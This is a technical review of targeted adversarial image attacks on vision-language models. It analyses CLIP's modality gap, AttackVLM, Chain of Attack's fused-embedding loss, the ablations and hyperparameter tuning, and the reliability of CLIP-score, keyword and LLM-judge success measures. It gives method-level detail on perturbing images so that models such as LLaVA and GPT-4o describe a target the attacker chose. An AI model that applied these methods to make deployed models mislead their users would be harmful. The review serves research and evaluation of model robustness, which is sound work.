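Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, traced the problem to the comparison between image and text embeddings, which loses track of which property belongs to which object. On three sets of artificial scenes, CLIP chose between a correct and a swapped caption with 50% to 56% accuracy. They then trained linear classifiers on image and text embeddings separately to name the property of a given object, such as the colour of the cube. These were right at least 95% of the time on image embeddings and at least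 99% on text embeddings, so each embedding does record which property belongs to which object.

This supports the reasoning behind MF-ii, which compares images only with images, but it fits the size of the reversal less well. An attack that lost only the word order should make the victim describe the right objects in the wrong arrangement. That description would share most of its words with the target, so it should score well above an unrelated answer. But MF-it raised MiniGPT-4's score only from 0.417 to 0.443, so the victim mostly seems not to describe the right objects either.

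Neither of these papers involves adversarial images, so the link to transfer is an inference, but it is fairly simple to test. Koishigarina and colleagues recovered much of the lost information by applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings. If word order is what limits MF-it, images aimed at the transformed embeddings should transfer better.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

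In CLIP, two unrelated photographs usually have more similar embeddings than a photograph and its own caption. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found an average similarity of 0.47 between photographs and 0.51 between captions in a set of 5,000 photograph-caption pairs. A photograph and its matching caption typically have a similarity of about 0.3. Images and sentences occupy separate regions of the embedding space, and Liang and colleagues called the distance between them the modality gap. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1.

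These figures fit together. Write m for the average image embedding and n for the average text embedding. The squared length of each average equals the average similarity within its group, so

$$\lVert m-n\rVert^2=0.47+0.51-2\,m\cdot n=0.82^2$$

This gives m · n ≈ 0.15, the expected similarity between a photograph and an unrelated sentence. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.142 for such pairs.

The gap is an obvious suspect for MF-it's poor transfer. To match a sentence closely, the image's embedding may have to leave the region where images normally lie, and other models have no experience of images there. But a score of 0.570 does not prove that this has happened. Each embedding is the sum of its group's average and a remainder specific to that picture or sentence. The remainders have average squared lengths of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 and 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. If they are at right angles to both averages,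 the highest possible similarity is

$$0.15+\sqrt{0.53\times0.49}\approx0.66$$

An MF-it image could therefore reach 0.570 while keeping the part of its embedding that all images share. This calculation is rough because it treats averages as if they applied to every image, but it means the gap has to be tested directly.

Freiberger and colleagues narrowed the gap in CLIP itself by moving the image and text embeddings towards each other along the line between their centres. They chose a shift that largely preserved the model's accuracy. Their altered photograph outscored 99.76% of real photographs before the shift and 1.92% after it. When they built a new image against the shifted model, it outscored 44.64%, so the gap seems to explain much of the effect but not all of it. They also found that the altered photograph's embedding had a similarity of 0.29 to that of the original, which is below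 the average for two unrelated photographs in Liang and colleagues' sample, although the CLIP versions may differ.

This is good evidence that the gap helps text-matched images get inflated scores on the surrogate, but Freiberger and colleagues did not test whether closing the gap improves transfer to other models. Their attack was also more demanding than MF-it because it matched one image to many captions. It worked poorly with budgets of 10 or less, while AttackVLM matches one sentence with a budget of 8.

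Researchers disagree about what causes the gap, but an attacker who uses CLIP as the surrogate has to deal with it either way. Liang and colleagues found the gap even in models with random weights, because each untrained encoder confines its outputs to its own narrow cone, and they argued that contrastive training then preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training even in a simulation without these starting conditions, and attributes it to the contrastive training itself. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) similarly summarizes later findings as showing that the gap is built into contrastive models.

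*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compared several versions of CLIP and found that the angles between images and texts stay much the same from one version to another, while the angles between images do not. This suggests the opposite result, that MF-it should transfer better than MF-ii. However, the comparison used ordinary images, and the agreement between models may not extend to images as unusual as one that scores 0.570.

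Text can still work as a target despite the gap between image and text embeddings. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a targeted attack that uses CLIP and text labels. It subtracts the source label's embedding from the target label's, say "street" from "otter", and tries to move the image's embedding in the resulting direction rather than directly toward the target label's embedding. It also steers the image away from other labels. If all text embeddings share a constant offset from the image embeddings, the subtraction removes it, and the image no longer has to cross the gap to match its target.

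## What does Chain of Attack add?

Chain of Attack aims at a sentence and a picture together, while AttackVLM aims at one or the other. It also describes the altered image in words after every change and uses that description in the next step. Xie and colleagues designed it because they thought earlier transfer attacks concentrated on visual features and used text only coarsely. The rest of the set-up, including the budget of 8 and the 100 steps of size 1, follows AttackVLM closely. The surrogate is CLIP's ViT-B/16.

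### Two pairs in place of one target

Before the loop starts, the attacker prepares two pairs, each consisting of an image and a text.

1. A language model (GPT-4) shortens the target sentence to what a picture could show. One MS-COCO sentence describes a little girl taking a tennis lesson to learn how to play. The shortened version keeps the girl and the lesson and drops the purpose, which nobody could see in a photograph.
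2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture of the target. This picture and the shortened sentence form the target pair.
3. A captioning model describes the clean photograph. The photograph and its caption form the clean pair. The main paper names MiniGPT-4 as the captioner here, while the supplement names GPT-4.

The attacker then turns each pair into a single vector, the fused embedding, which Xie and colleagues call a modality-aware embedding. With f and g again standing for the surrogate's image and text encoders, a picture x with text T gives

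$$F=\alpha\,f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(T)$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.7 the picture contributes 70% and the text 30%.

Comparing one fused embedding with another avoids part of the difficulty that MF-it has with the modality gap. A fused embedding always contains some image and some text, so two of them share the same mixture of offsets. The averages that Liang and colleagues measured give a rough idea of the result. Take α = 0.5, and use similarities of 0.47 between unrelated photographs, 0.51 between unrelated captions, 0.15 between a photograph and an unrelated sentence, and 0.3 between a photograph and its own caption. The cosine similarity of two unrelated pairs is then

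$$\frac{0.25\,(0.47+0.51+0.15+0.15)}{0.25\,(1+1+2\times0.3)}\approx0.49$$

Other values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 give similarities between 0.47 and 0.51. An attack on fused embeddings therefore starts at a similarity of about 0.5 to its target, which matters for the loss.

### From a bird to a baseball field

Each round of the attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker adds the current perturbation to the clean photograph, and the surrogate's image encoder embeds the result.
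2. ClipCap, a public captioning model built on CLIP, describes the altered image in a sentence. The surrogate's text encoder embeds that sentence.
3. The attacker blends the two embeddings, with the same α as before, into a fused embedding for the altered image.
4. The loss compares this embedding with the two prepared pairs. It is meant to reward similarity to the target pair and penalise similarity to the clean pair. Xie and colleagues call this Targeted Contrastive Matching.
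5. The attacker follows the gradient for one step and clips the perturbation to the budget.

The "chain" is the sequence of captions this produces. In the main example from Xie and colleagues, the photograph shows a black and white bird on rocks among purple flowers, and the target is a man and a boy playing baseball on a grass field. ClipCap first describes the altered image as a biological species on a rock, then as a bird in the park. The next caption shown describes a baseball player catching a ball in the outfield. The captions after that describe a young boy playing baseball in a park, the same boy in the outfield, and finally two young boys playing baseball on a field. The CLIP score against the target sentence, multiplied by 100, rises from 51.9 for the first caption to 93.6 for the last.

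The largest single rise, from 61.4 to 78.9, comes when the baseball player replaces the bird. The park seems to remain after that change, perhaps because a bird and a ball game can both appear against grass. The last caption is still wrong about the people, describing two boys instead of a man and a boy.

The score does not always rise so steadily. In another chain, which starts from a photograph of chickens and targets a vase of flowers, it slips from 74.6 to 74.2 between the captions describing a girl with flowers and a bouquet in a shop window. ClipCap wrote these captions too, so they show how one public captioner describes the image at each step. The victim model, which the attacker has not yet contacted, may describe it differently. For the vase target, UniDiffuser repeated the target sentence word for word, while SmallCap described flowers on a table and scored 76.6.

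### What a caption can do to the gradient

A small change to the pixels either leaves ClipCap's caption the same or changes it abruptly, as with the victim's answers in MF-tt, so no useful gradient can pass through the caption. The attacker can differentiate through the surrogate's image encoder but has to treat the caption's embedding as fixed during each step.

How much the caption matters then depends on a detail that the paper presents in two ways. The derivation below is based on the published formulas, but Xie and colleagues do not carry it out.

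The printed algorithm compares fused embeddings by plain inner products. Leaving aside the outer parts of the loss for now, the quantity the attacker wants to raise is

$$a=F_{\text{tar}}\cdot F_{\text{adv}}-\beta\,F_{\text{clean}}\cdot F_{\text{adv}}$$

where β sets how strongly the attack avoids the clean pair. Only the image part of F_adv depends on the pixels. With J for the matrix of derivatives of the image embedding with respect to the pixel values, the gradient is

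$$\nabla_x a=\alpha\,J^{\top}\big(F_{\text{tar}}-\beta F_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The new caption drops out of the gradient because it only adds a constant to *a* at each step. The vector in brackets never changes during the attack, so an attacker could switch ClipCap off and still get the same direction at every step, unless the outer parts of the loss cause a reversal or stop.

In this form, Chain of Attack would be AttackVLM with a different fixed target. That target could still be better, because subtracting β times the clean pair removes a fraction β of the offset that all texts share, much as *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* does by subtracting one label from another.

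The pseudocode that Xie and colleagues print in their supplement works differently. It scales every embedding to length 1, blends the image and the caption, and then scales the blend to length 1 again. Write u for the scaled embedding of the altered image, c for that of its caption, and w for the blend:

$$w=\alpha\,u+(1-\alpha)\,c$$

F_tar and F_clean now also have length 1, so a is the cosine similarity to the target pair minus β times the cosine similarity to the clean pair. The rule for the gradient of a cosine, which AttackVLM also relies on, gives

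$$\nabla_w a=\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big(F_{\text{tar}}-\beta F_{\text{clean}}-a\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big)$$

This time the caption remains, because w contains it. On the way back to the pixels, any part of the bracket that lies along u has no effect, since a vector of fixed length can only turn. With J_u for the derivatives of u, what remains is

$$\nabla_x a=\frac{\alpha}{\lVert w\rVert}\,J_u^{\top}\big(F_{\text{tar}}-\beta F_{\text{clean}}-k\,c\big),\qquad k=\frac{a\,(1-\alpha)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

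The caption acts as an offset that changes whenever ClipCap's description does. Its sign depends on how far the attack has progressed. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.7 and w has a length of 0.81, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.3 between image and caption. Early on, when the similarity is 0.5 to the target pair and 0.95 to the clean pair, a is −0.165 and k is about −0.10. The gradient then pulls the image slightly towards its current caption, even though that caption still describes the bird. Later, when these similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, a is 0.45 and k is about 0.28, so the gradient pushes the image away from its caption.

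The later push is easier to understand than the early pull. If ClipCap already describes a boy playing baseball, the caption's half of the fused embedding supplies the boy and the baseball. Moving the image further in that direction then gains less, so the gradient gives relatively more weight to what the caption lacks. The fixed part of the bracket has a length of about 0.9. Compared with that, the caption's correction is modest in the early case and nearly a third as large in the later case. A smaller α makes the correction larger because it gives the caption more weight in the blend.

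### One loss in two versions

The outer part of the loss is harder to reconcile. In the paper's equation it is

$$L=\max\big(\,\lvert s_{\text{tar}}-\beta s_{\text{clean}}\rvert+\gamma,\;0\,\big)$$

where s_tar and s_clean are the similarities to the target pair and the clean pair, and γ is a margin. The pseudocode has no absolute value and fixes the margin at 1 − β:

$$L=\max\big(\,s_{\text{tar}}-\beta s_{\text{clean}}+1-\beta,\;0\,\big)$$

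In both versions the attacker moves the image in the direction that increases L.

When s_tar is smaller than β times s_clean, the difference is negative, so increasing its absolute value makes it more negative. The attack would then move away from the target pair and towards the clean one. With a positive γ, the outer maximum also never has any effect, and γ does not influence the gradient.

The pseudocode's loss is a hinge, a function that is flat at zero up to some point and then rises. In ordinary contrastive training, a network minimises a hinge, so the flat part covers examples that are already far enough apart and training can leave them alone. Here the attacker maximises it. The flat part therefore covers the images on which the attack is doing worst, and on those it supplies no gradient at all. The hinge is active only if

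$$\frac{1+s_{\text{tar}}}{1+s_{\text{clean}}}>\beta$$

At the start of an attack, s_tar should be near 0.5, based on the estimate above, and s_clean should be near 1 because the image has barely changed. The next table shows what both losses give for s_tar = 0.5 and s_clean = 0.95 at the four values of β for which Xie and colleagues report results.

| β | s_tar − β s_clean | Absolute value | Value inside the hinge | Hinge |
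|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.355 | Pushes the wrong way | −0.255 | No gradient |
| 0.8 | −0.260 | Pushes the wrong way | −0.060 | No gradient |
| 0.7 | −0.165 | Pushes the wrong way | 0.135 | Works |
| 0.6 | −0.070 | Pushes the wrong way | 0.330 | Works |

Yet the attack worked at all four values. On ViECap, it reached a CLIP score of 77.5 at β = 0.9, compared with 44.2 for unaltered photographs. Under the hinge, an attack that starts with zero gradient would never change the image. The starting similarities are estimates from other data, but they would have to be badly wrong for the gradient to be nonzero at β = 0.9. With s_clean at 0.95, s_tar would need to exceed 0.755 before the attack began.

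The main results may well have used β = 0.7, where the hinge works. Xie and colleagues vary α in one table and β in another. For ViECap and UniDiffuser, the α = 0.9 row in the first table matches the β = 0.7 row in the second in every column. This suggests that they held β at 0.7 while varying α.

The description is inconsistent in other details too. The equations start from random noise, while the pseudocode starts from zero. The printed algorithm adds each new perturbation to the already altered image, which could exceed the budget, but the pseudocode adds it to the clean photograph each time. The pseudocode cannot be the program that produced the results, because it passes the image through the encoder twice and uses α for both the blending weight and the step size.

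The published description is inconsistent, and someone who implemented the printed equation literally would probably get an attack that fails. This doesn't show that the results are wrong. Xie and colleagues link to a code repository, which is a better guide than the paper to which loss they used.

The choice of β seems to make little difference. Across the four settings, the CLIP score varies by at most 1.3 points on any of the four victim models. Xie and colleagues set the margin γ to 1 − β in all these runs, so its effect can't be separated from that of β.

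### Which parts help

To measure what each component contributes, Xie and colleagues started from MF-ii on UniDiffuser and added the components one at a time.

| Attack on UniDiffuser | CLIP score | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 70.0 | 90.0% |
| With fused embeddings | 71.3 | 90.6% |
| With a new caption at every step | 73.8 | 91.7% |
| With the contrastive loss | 75.2 | 94.2% |

In the ablation, the new captions add the most to the CLIP score, 2.5 of the 5.2 points gained, and the contrastive loss adds the most to the success rate, 2.5 of the 4.2 points. With plain inner products, the captions should have added almost nothing, because they would not have affected the gradient's direction. The ablation therefore fits the pseudocode, which normalises the embeddings, better than the printed algorithm, which uses plain inner products.

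These differences are only one to three points on one victim, without error bars, so the ranking of the components is uncertain. The table also has no row for GPT-4's shortening of the target sentences. A shorter sentence with only visible content is probably easier for any attack to reproduce, and Xie and colleagues don't say whether MF-ii used the shortened sentences too. If it didn't, some of Chain of Attack's lead probably comes from easier targets.

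The number of steps matters more than any single component. On UniDiffuser, the CLIP score was 40.2 for clean photographs, 61.8 after 10 steps, 73.7 after 50 and 75.2 after 100. About 60% of the gain came in the first 10 steps, by which point many pixel values could already be at their limits. The remaining 40% came mostly from revising changes the attack had already made.

Raising the perturbation budget ε from 8 to 32 increased the CLIP score by only 0.2 points on ViECap, 0.8 on SmallCap, 0.5 on UniDiffuser and 0.6 on the smaller LLaVA. One possible reason is that the attack didn't use the larger budget. It takes 100 steps of size 1, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign at random will typically end up about 10 units from its starting value, well short of 32. An example from Xie and colleagues fits this explanation: LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between two images, rose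 only from 0.409 at a budget of 16 to 0.412 at 32. The small gains are therefore weak evidence that larger perturbations are useless, because 100 steps of size 1 may simply be unable to exploit them.

The effect on the victim model is also fragile. In one example, the original photograph shows a person holding a large carp, and the target is a man flying a kite in a park. UniDiffuser still described a kite when a little random noise was added to the adversarial image. With more noise, it described a man holding a large fish in the grass, which combines the original fish with the target's setting.

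### Results against AttackVLM

Xie and colleagues compared Chain of Attack with MF-ii on five victims.

| Victim | Success, MF-ii | Success, Chain of Attack | CLIP score, MF-ii | CLIP score, Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 76.6% | 98.4% | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| SmallCap | 47.1% | 56.8% | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| UniDiffuser | 90.0% | 94.2% | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.6% | 14.5% | 44.9 | 48.7 |
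| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 3.6% | 12.3% | 45.2 | 45.8 |

Chain of Attack has the highest success rate and CLIP score on every victim model. It improves both most clearly on ViECap. There was little room for improvement on UniDiffuser, where the success rate was already above 90%.

LLaVA looks like the most important case, because it is the only one of the five victims that works as a general assistant, and the success rate on it more than triples. But the CLIP scores don't support so large a change. On LLaVA-13B, unaltered photographs score 44.3 and Chain of Attack's images score 45.8, so the average answer is hardly closer to the target than a correct description of the photograph would be. The success rate comes from a language-model judge that gives half a point to an answer that is merely wrong, and these half points may account for most of the rate on LLaVA.

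An attack can count as a success even when the answer only loosely matches the target. In one example that Xie and colleagues present as a success in the supplement, the original photograph shows part of a large marine animal and the target is a black and white cat sitting on a park bench. LLaVA described a blue and white cat lying on a bed with blue fabric. The answer includes the target's cat but not the bench, and the blue probably comes from the water in the original photograph. When asked whether the animal could be a marine creature, LLaVA answered that the picture showed a cat against a blue background.

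Both attacks also made LLaVA-13B less accurate on tasks with right and wrong answers. Its accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 67.0% on clean images to 42.0% with MF-ii and 33.0% with Chain of Attack. The two attacks were almost equally effective on ImageNet classification, where accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.7% with MF-ii and 39.4% with Chain of Attack. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, so these figures measure untargeted damage.

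The classification result is also hard to reconcile with the captions. MF-ii cut LLaVA-13B's classification accuracy by more than half, yet by the judge's scores it misled the same model in only 6.9% of captions. A wrong label can be a much smaller mistake than a wrong description, but Xie and colleagues don't explain why the gap is so large.

Chain of Attack also scores slightly higher than AttackVLM's query-based stage on UniDiffuser, with a CLIP score of 75.2 against 74.3. It needs about 100 ClipCap captions per image, which the attacker can generate privately, while AttackVLM needs about 800 answers from the victim. But testing on UniDiffuser favors Chain of Attack, because queries helped AttackVLM much less on that model than on LLaVA or Img2Prompt.

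### Choosing α with the victim's help

The headline CLIP scores come from more than one version of the attack. Xie and colleagues chose their hyperparameters by grid search. For each of the four victim models in their test of α, the headline score is the best score in that test.

| Victim | MF-ii | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 75.4 | **82.3** | 82.1 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 76.7 |
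| SmallCap | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.8 | 66.8 | **67.2** | 66.7 |
| UniDiffuser | 70.0 | 71.2 | **75.2** | 74.9 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.2 | **48.7** | 45.7 | 45.4 |

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attacker has no knowledge of the victim. The best weight ranges from 0.1 on ViECap, where text makes up 90% of the blend, to 0.7 on SmallCap. An attacker can find the best weight for a victim only by sending it images and scoring the answers. That takes far fewer queries than AttackVLM's second stage, but it still relies on feedback from the victim.

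An attacker who guessed wrong, tuning α on ViECap and then attacking SmallCap, would score 59.2, well below the 65.8 of plain MF-ii.

A fixed α of 0.5 avoids this problem. Chain of Attack then scores 80.6, 66.8, 74.9 and 48.7 on the four victims in the table, compared with 75.4, 65.8, 70.0 and 44.9 for MF-ii. It still leads on all four, though by only 1.0 point on SmallCap. An attacker could also have chosen 0.5 without using the victim's own results, because for each victim, 0.5 is the α with the best average score on the other three. So the tuning exaggerates the lead but doesn't account for all of it, at least on CLIP scores. Xie and colleagues report no success rates for a fixed α, so it is unknown how much of the 98.4% success rate on ViECap depends on the tuning. They also give no results by α for LLaVA-13B.

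The best blend for each model partly matches the earlier comparison of sentences and pictures as targets. A text-heavy blend works best on ViECap, where MF-it did about as well as MF-ii, and a picture-heavy blend works best on SmallCap, where MF-ii was far ahead. UniDiffuser is an exception, because its best blend is 70% text even though MF-ii beat MF-it there.

The LLaVA-7B score of 48.7 may be wrong. It is 2.5 points higher than the score at α = 0.3 and 3.0 points higher than at α = 0.7, a much sharper peak than on the other victim models. The supplement also lists identical CLIP scores for Chain of Attack's images on LLaVA-7B and GPT-4o, across all five text encoders and their average, even though the reported success rates for the two models differ. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. If it is LLaVA-7B's, the model's true score at α = 0.5 is unknown, and the scores at α =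 0.3 and 0.7 suggest a lead over MF-ii of about one point.

Chain of Attack's fused embedding adds text to the target, but its image part is still a single embedding of the whole picture. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), who propose a rival method in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, argue that this makes the attack too coarse to change one object and leave the rest alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), who propose another in *SGHA-Attack*, object that Chain of Attack relies on a single target picture and matches only the surrogate's final layer, which they think ties the adversarial image too closely to that surrogate.

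## How is success measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the label matches the target. A vision-language model answers in free text and will rarely repeat a target sentence word for word, so researchers have to decide how closely its answer must match. Their rules differ so much that the same answer can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

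### The CLIP score starts at about 0.4

In AttackVLM's tests, descriptions of unaltered photographs scored between 0.39 and 0.46 against unrelated targets, because even unrelated captions have fairly similar embeddings. Only the rise above this baseline is evidence of an attack's effect.

The results that Xie and colleagues report for MF-ii show that the raw score can make an attack look partly successful when it has almost no effect. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, MF-ii scores 70.0 on UniDiffuser and 44.9 on LLaVA-7B. But unaltered photographs score 40.2 on UniDiffuser and 44.6 on LLaVA-7B, so the attack raises the score by 29.8 points on the first model and 0.3 points on the second. Its targeted success rates are 90.0% and 2.6%, respectively.

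The baseline also changes with the set-up. For LLaVA-7B it is 33.7 with CLIP's ViT-L/14 text encoder and 48.1 with the ViT-B/16 text encoder. Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA under other conditions and had a baseline of 38.8 on the same scale. Their MF-ii score of 40.0 is therefore a larger rise than the 44.9 above.

Even a larger rise in the score doesn't always mean a higher success rate. Xie and colleagues also ran AttackBard, an earlier attack first aimed at Google's Bard. It raised the score by about 10 points on UniDiffuser and by less than 3 on ViECap (leaving out one encoder, whose printed figure for UniDiffuser looks wrong). Yet its targeted success rate was 8.1% on UniDiffuser and 15.5% on ViECap. They also object that a rise from 40 to 45 doesn't show whether an answer has moved closer to the target or only further from the original.

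Another concern is that CLIP encoders score attacks built on CLIP, though this is a smaller problem for a pure transfer attack than for MF-tt. The text encoder receives only the victim model's sentence, not the image containing the engineered pattern, so the pattern can't inflate the score directly.

Chain of Attack used ViT-B/16 as its surrogate in the attack on UniDiffuser. The score rose by 34.3 points when measured with ViT-B/16's own text encoder, and by 32.9 to 39.3 points with the other four encoders. This rough check gives no sign that the surrogate's encoder inflates the score. All five encoders could still share a bias, such as overrating the similarity of texts that have words in common, so an unrelated text encoder would be a better test.

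### A judge with three scores

Xie and colleagues wanted a measure that people could interpret, so they gave GPT-4 three texts: a description of the original photograph, the target sentence and the victim model's answer. GPT-4 reasons step by step and then gives one of three scores.

- An answer similar to the original description scores 0. In the printed example, the original is a boy holding a large fish and the answer is a man holding a large fish.
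- An answer unrelated to both texts scores 0.5, meaning that the attack fooled the victim without producing the target.
- An answer that roughly matches the target, with the same main objects, scores 1. "A few guys playing beach volleyball" and a group of men playing volleyball on the beach count as a match.

The rule for a score of 1 seems to contain a mistake. It compares the generated text with "the actual generated text", so every answer would match itself. The intended comparison seems to be with the target text, which is what GPT-4 uses in the printed examples.

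The three rules also leave some answers without a clear score. One target was a horse-drawn trolley full of people, and the victim model described a small bus on a street. GPT-4 described the bus as related to the target but gave it 0.5, the score for unrelated answers. The rules also don't clearly cover an answer that mixes the original image with the target, such as the man holding a fish in a grassy park.

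The published formula averages the scores over all images. The results, however, give two rates, "target" and "fool", and the second includes both full successes and answers that were only fooled. If the target rate is the average, the two rates reveal how often each score occurred. Write h for the share of images scoring 1 and f for the share scoring 0.5:

$$T=h+\tfrac{1}{2}f,\qquad F=h+f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=2T-F$$

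| Victim and attack | Target rate T | Fool rate F | Implied full successes h | Implied fooled only f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, MF-ii | 90.0% | 98.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% |
| UniDiffuser, Chain of Attack | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-7B, MF-ii | 2.6% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| LLaVA-7B, Chain of Attack | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-13B, MF-ii | 3.6% | 6.9% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
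| LLaVA-13B, Chain of Attack | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% | 24.0% |

On this reading, Chain of Attack hardly ever made LLaVA describe the target. It made LLaVA give unrelated answers far more often than MF-ii did, and nearly all of its apparent lead in targeted success comes from the half points.

Reading the target rate as an average of these scores is an inference, but the numbers support it. Such an average cannot fall below half the fool rate, whereas the share of full successes could. In all 25 combinations of victim and attack that Xie and colleagues report, the target rate is at least half the fool rate. In the ten combinations involving LLaVA, the target rate is between 51% and 60% of the fool rate, as expected of an average if almost every fooled answer scored 0.5.

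Success rates also need a baseline, because a victim can misdescribe an unaltered photograph and the judge may then count it as fooled. Xie and colleagues print dashes instead of success rates for unaltered photographs. Their weakest attack fooled LLaVA-7B in 3.0% of cases and ViECap in 17.4%, so the missing baseline is probably small for LLaVA but could matter for ViECap.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does report a baseline for unaltered pictures, and it changes how the results should be read. On questions about text in pictures, the paper lists a success rate of 64.2% for its untargeted attack against LLaVA, but it also lists 51.2% for unaltered pictures. Its definition of success counts only answers that were right before the attack, so unaltered pictures should score zero. The figures look like ordinary error rates, in which case the attack added 13 percentage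 points.

### Keywords and pass marks

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack, their transfer attack, with two other measures. The first is the keyword matching rate. People label each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then checks the victim model's description for each keyword and accepts words of similar meaning, so "chew" can match "bite".

An image passes if the share of its keywords that are matched reaches a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Li and colleagues describe these thresholds as matching at least one keyword, more than half and all of them. The first description holds only for lists of four or fewer keywords, because one match out of five is 0.2 and would fail.

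The second measure uses a language model as a judge. The victim model describes both the adversarial image and the target picture, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counts as success. Its instructions are to ignore fine details and to give 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that share a general theme but describe it differently. An attack can therefore count as successful when the two descriptions share only a general theme.

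M-Attack had a 95% success rate against GPT-4o on 100 images when scored by the similarity judge. When scored by keywords, its rate was 82% if at least a quarter of them had to match, 54% at the middle threshold and 13% if all of them had to match. So at least 13 images passed the similarity judge without matching a quarter of their keywords. The strictest keyword rate probably understates success, since a good description of the target can leave out one labelled detail.

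Keywords can also match by chance. AttackVLM's success rate on GPT-4o at the lowest threshold was 8% whether the budget was 4, 8 or 16. A real effect should grow with the budget, so most of these matches may be coincidences, for example when the original and target images both contain a person.

Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 images and varied the similarity judge's pass mark. AnyAttack is a rival attack.

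| Pass mark | M-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.4 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Raising the pass mark from 0.3 to 0.4 increases M-Attack's lead on GPT-4o from a factor of two to more than seven. On Claude 3.5, the same change reverses which of the two attacks is ahead, though the gap at each pass mark is small enough to be sampling error.

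The rates at 0.5 and 0.7, which the table omits, are identical to those at 0.4 and 0.6 respectively for both attacks on every model tested, so the judge apparently uses only a few distinct scores. About a third of AnyAttack's images on GPT-4o score in the narrow band between the first two pass marks. If they score exactly 0.3, most of its success rate would depend on whether passing means "above 0.3" or "at least 0.3".

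### One answer under every measure

Suppose the photograph shows parked cars on a street, the target is "an otter swimming in a river", and the victim model outputs "a dog swimming in a lake". The target's keywords are "otter", "swimming" and "river".

| Measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| CLIP score | Well above the baseline, with no pass mark |
| Chain of Attack's judge | 0.5, because the animal is wrong |
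| Keywords, threshold 0.25 | Success, because "swimming" matches |
| Keywords, threshold 0.5 | Success only if "lake" counts as "river" |
| Keywords, threshold 1 | Failure, because there is no otter |
| Similarity judge, pass mark 0.3 | Success if the shared theme earns 0.4 |
| Similarity judge, pass mark 0.5 | Failure at the same score of 0.4 |
| Yes-or-no judge in *Grounding-Driven Attack* | Success, because the answer doesn't describe the street |

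The attack clearly disrupted the victim and moved its answer towards the target, but it didn't produce the otter the attacker wanted. Whether it succeeded depends on what the researcher set out to show. If the claim is that an attacker can choose the answer, the most relevant figure is the share of full scores or of complete keyword matches. The looser measures give credit for partial control, and the yes-or-no judge doesn't test for control at all.

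### Do the judges agree?

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few checks. Their judge receives the clean photograph and the victim's answer, and decides whether the answer could reasonably describe the photograph. It doesn't receive the adversarial image, which might mislead the judge as well as the victim. They asked four models the same question about 100 examples of attacks on LLaVA: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini.

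Agreement between pairs of these judges ranged from 84% of the examples for the two Gemini models to 98% for the two OpenAI models. The average over the six pairs is 90.3%, although the paper gives 91% in one place and 90.2% in another. In 82 of the 100 examples, all the judges that gave a valid answer agreed.

Agreement on 84% of examples is well above chance. If each judge rejected 55% of the answers, which is about the attack's reported success rate on LLaVA, two judges choosing at random would agree about half the time. But the choice of judge could still matter. Two judges that disagree on 16 examples out of 100 could report success rates up to 16 points apart, and the new attack leads its closest rival on LLaVA by 9.4 points. Because the same judge rates both attacks, though, its general strictness or leniency would partly cancel out in the comparison.

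The judges agreed less when they had to give graded scores. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that changes only two crossing lines of pixels. For each of two tasks, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini scored the same 60 answers, half from clean images and half from altered ones.

On question answering, the two judges agreed 93% of the time. Their caption scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, had a correlation of only 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.80. A stricter statistic, which also falls when one judge consistently scores higher than the other, was 0.30. GPT-4's scores were 3.3 points higher on average. Hu and colleagues therefore treat differences in caption scores as secondary evidence.

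None of these checks shows that the judges agree with people. Zhang and colleagues say they measured only consistency between models, and Hu and colleagues had no independent human ratings. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of their keyword results by hand but give no agreement rate. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so the judges could be wrong even when they all agree. A small set of answers scored by several people would be much better evidence than another automatic judge.

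### What has to match before two papers can be compared

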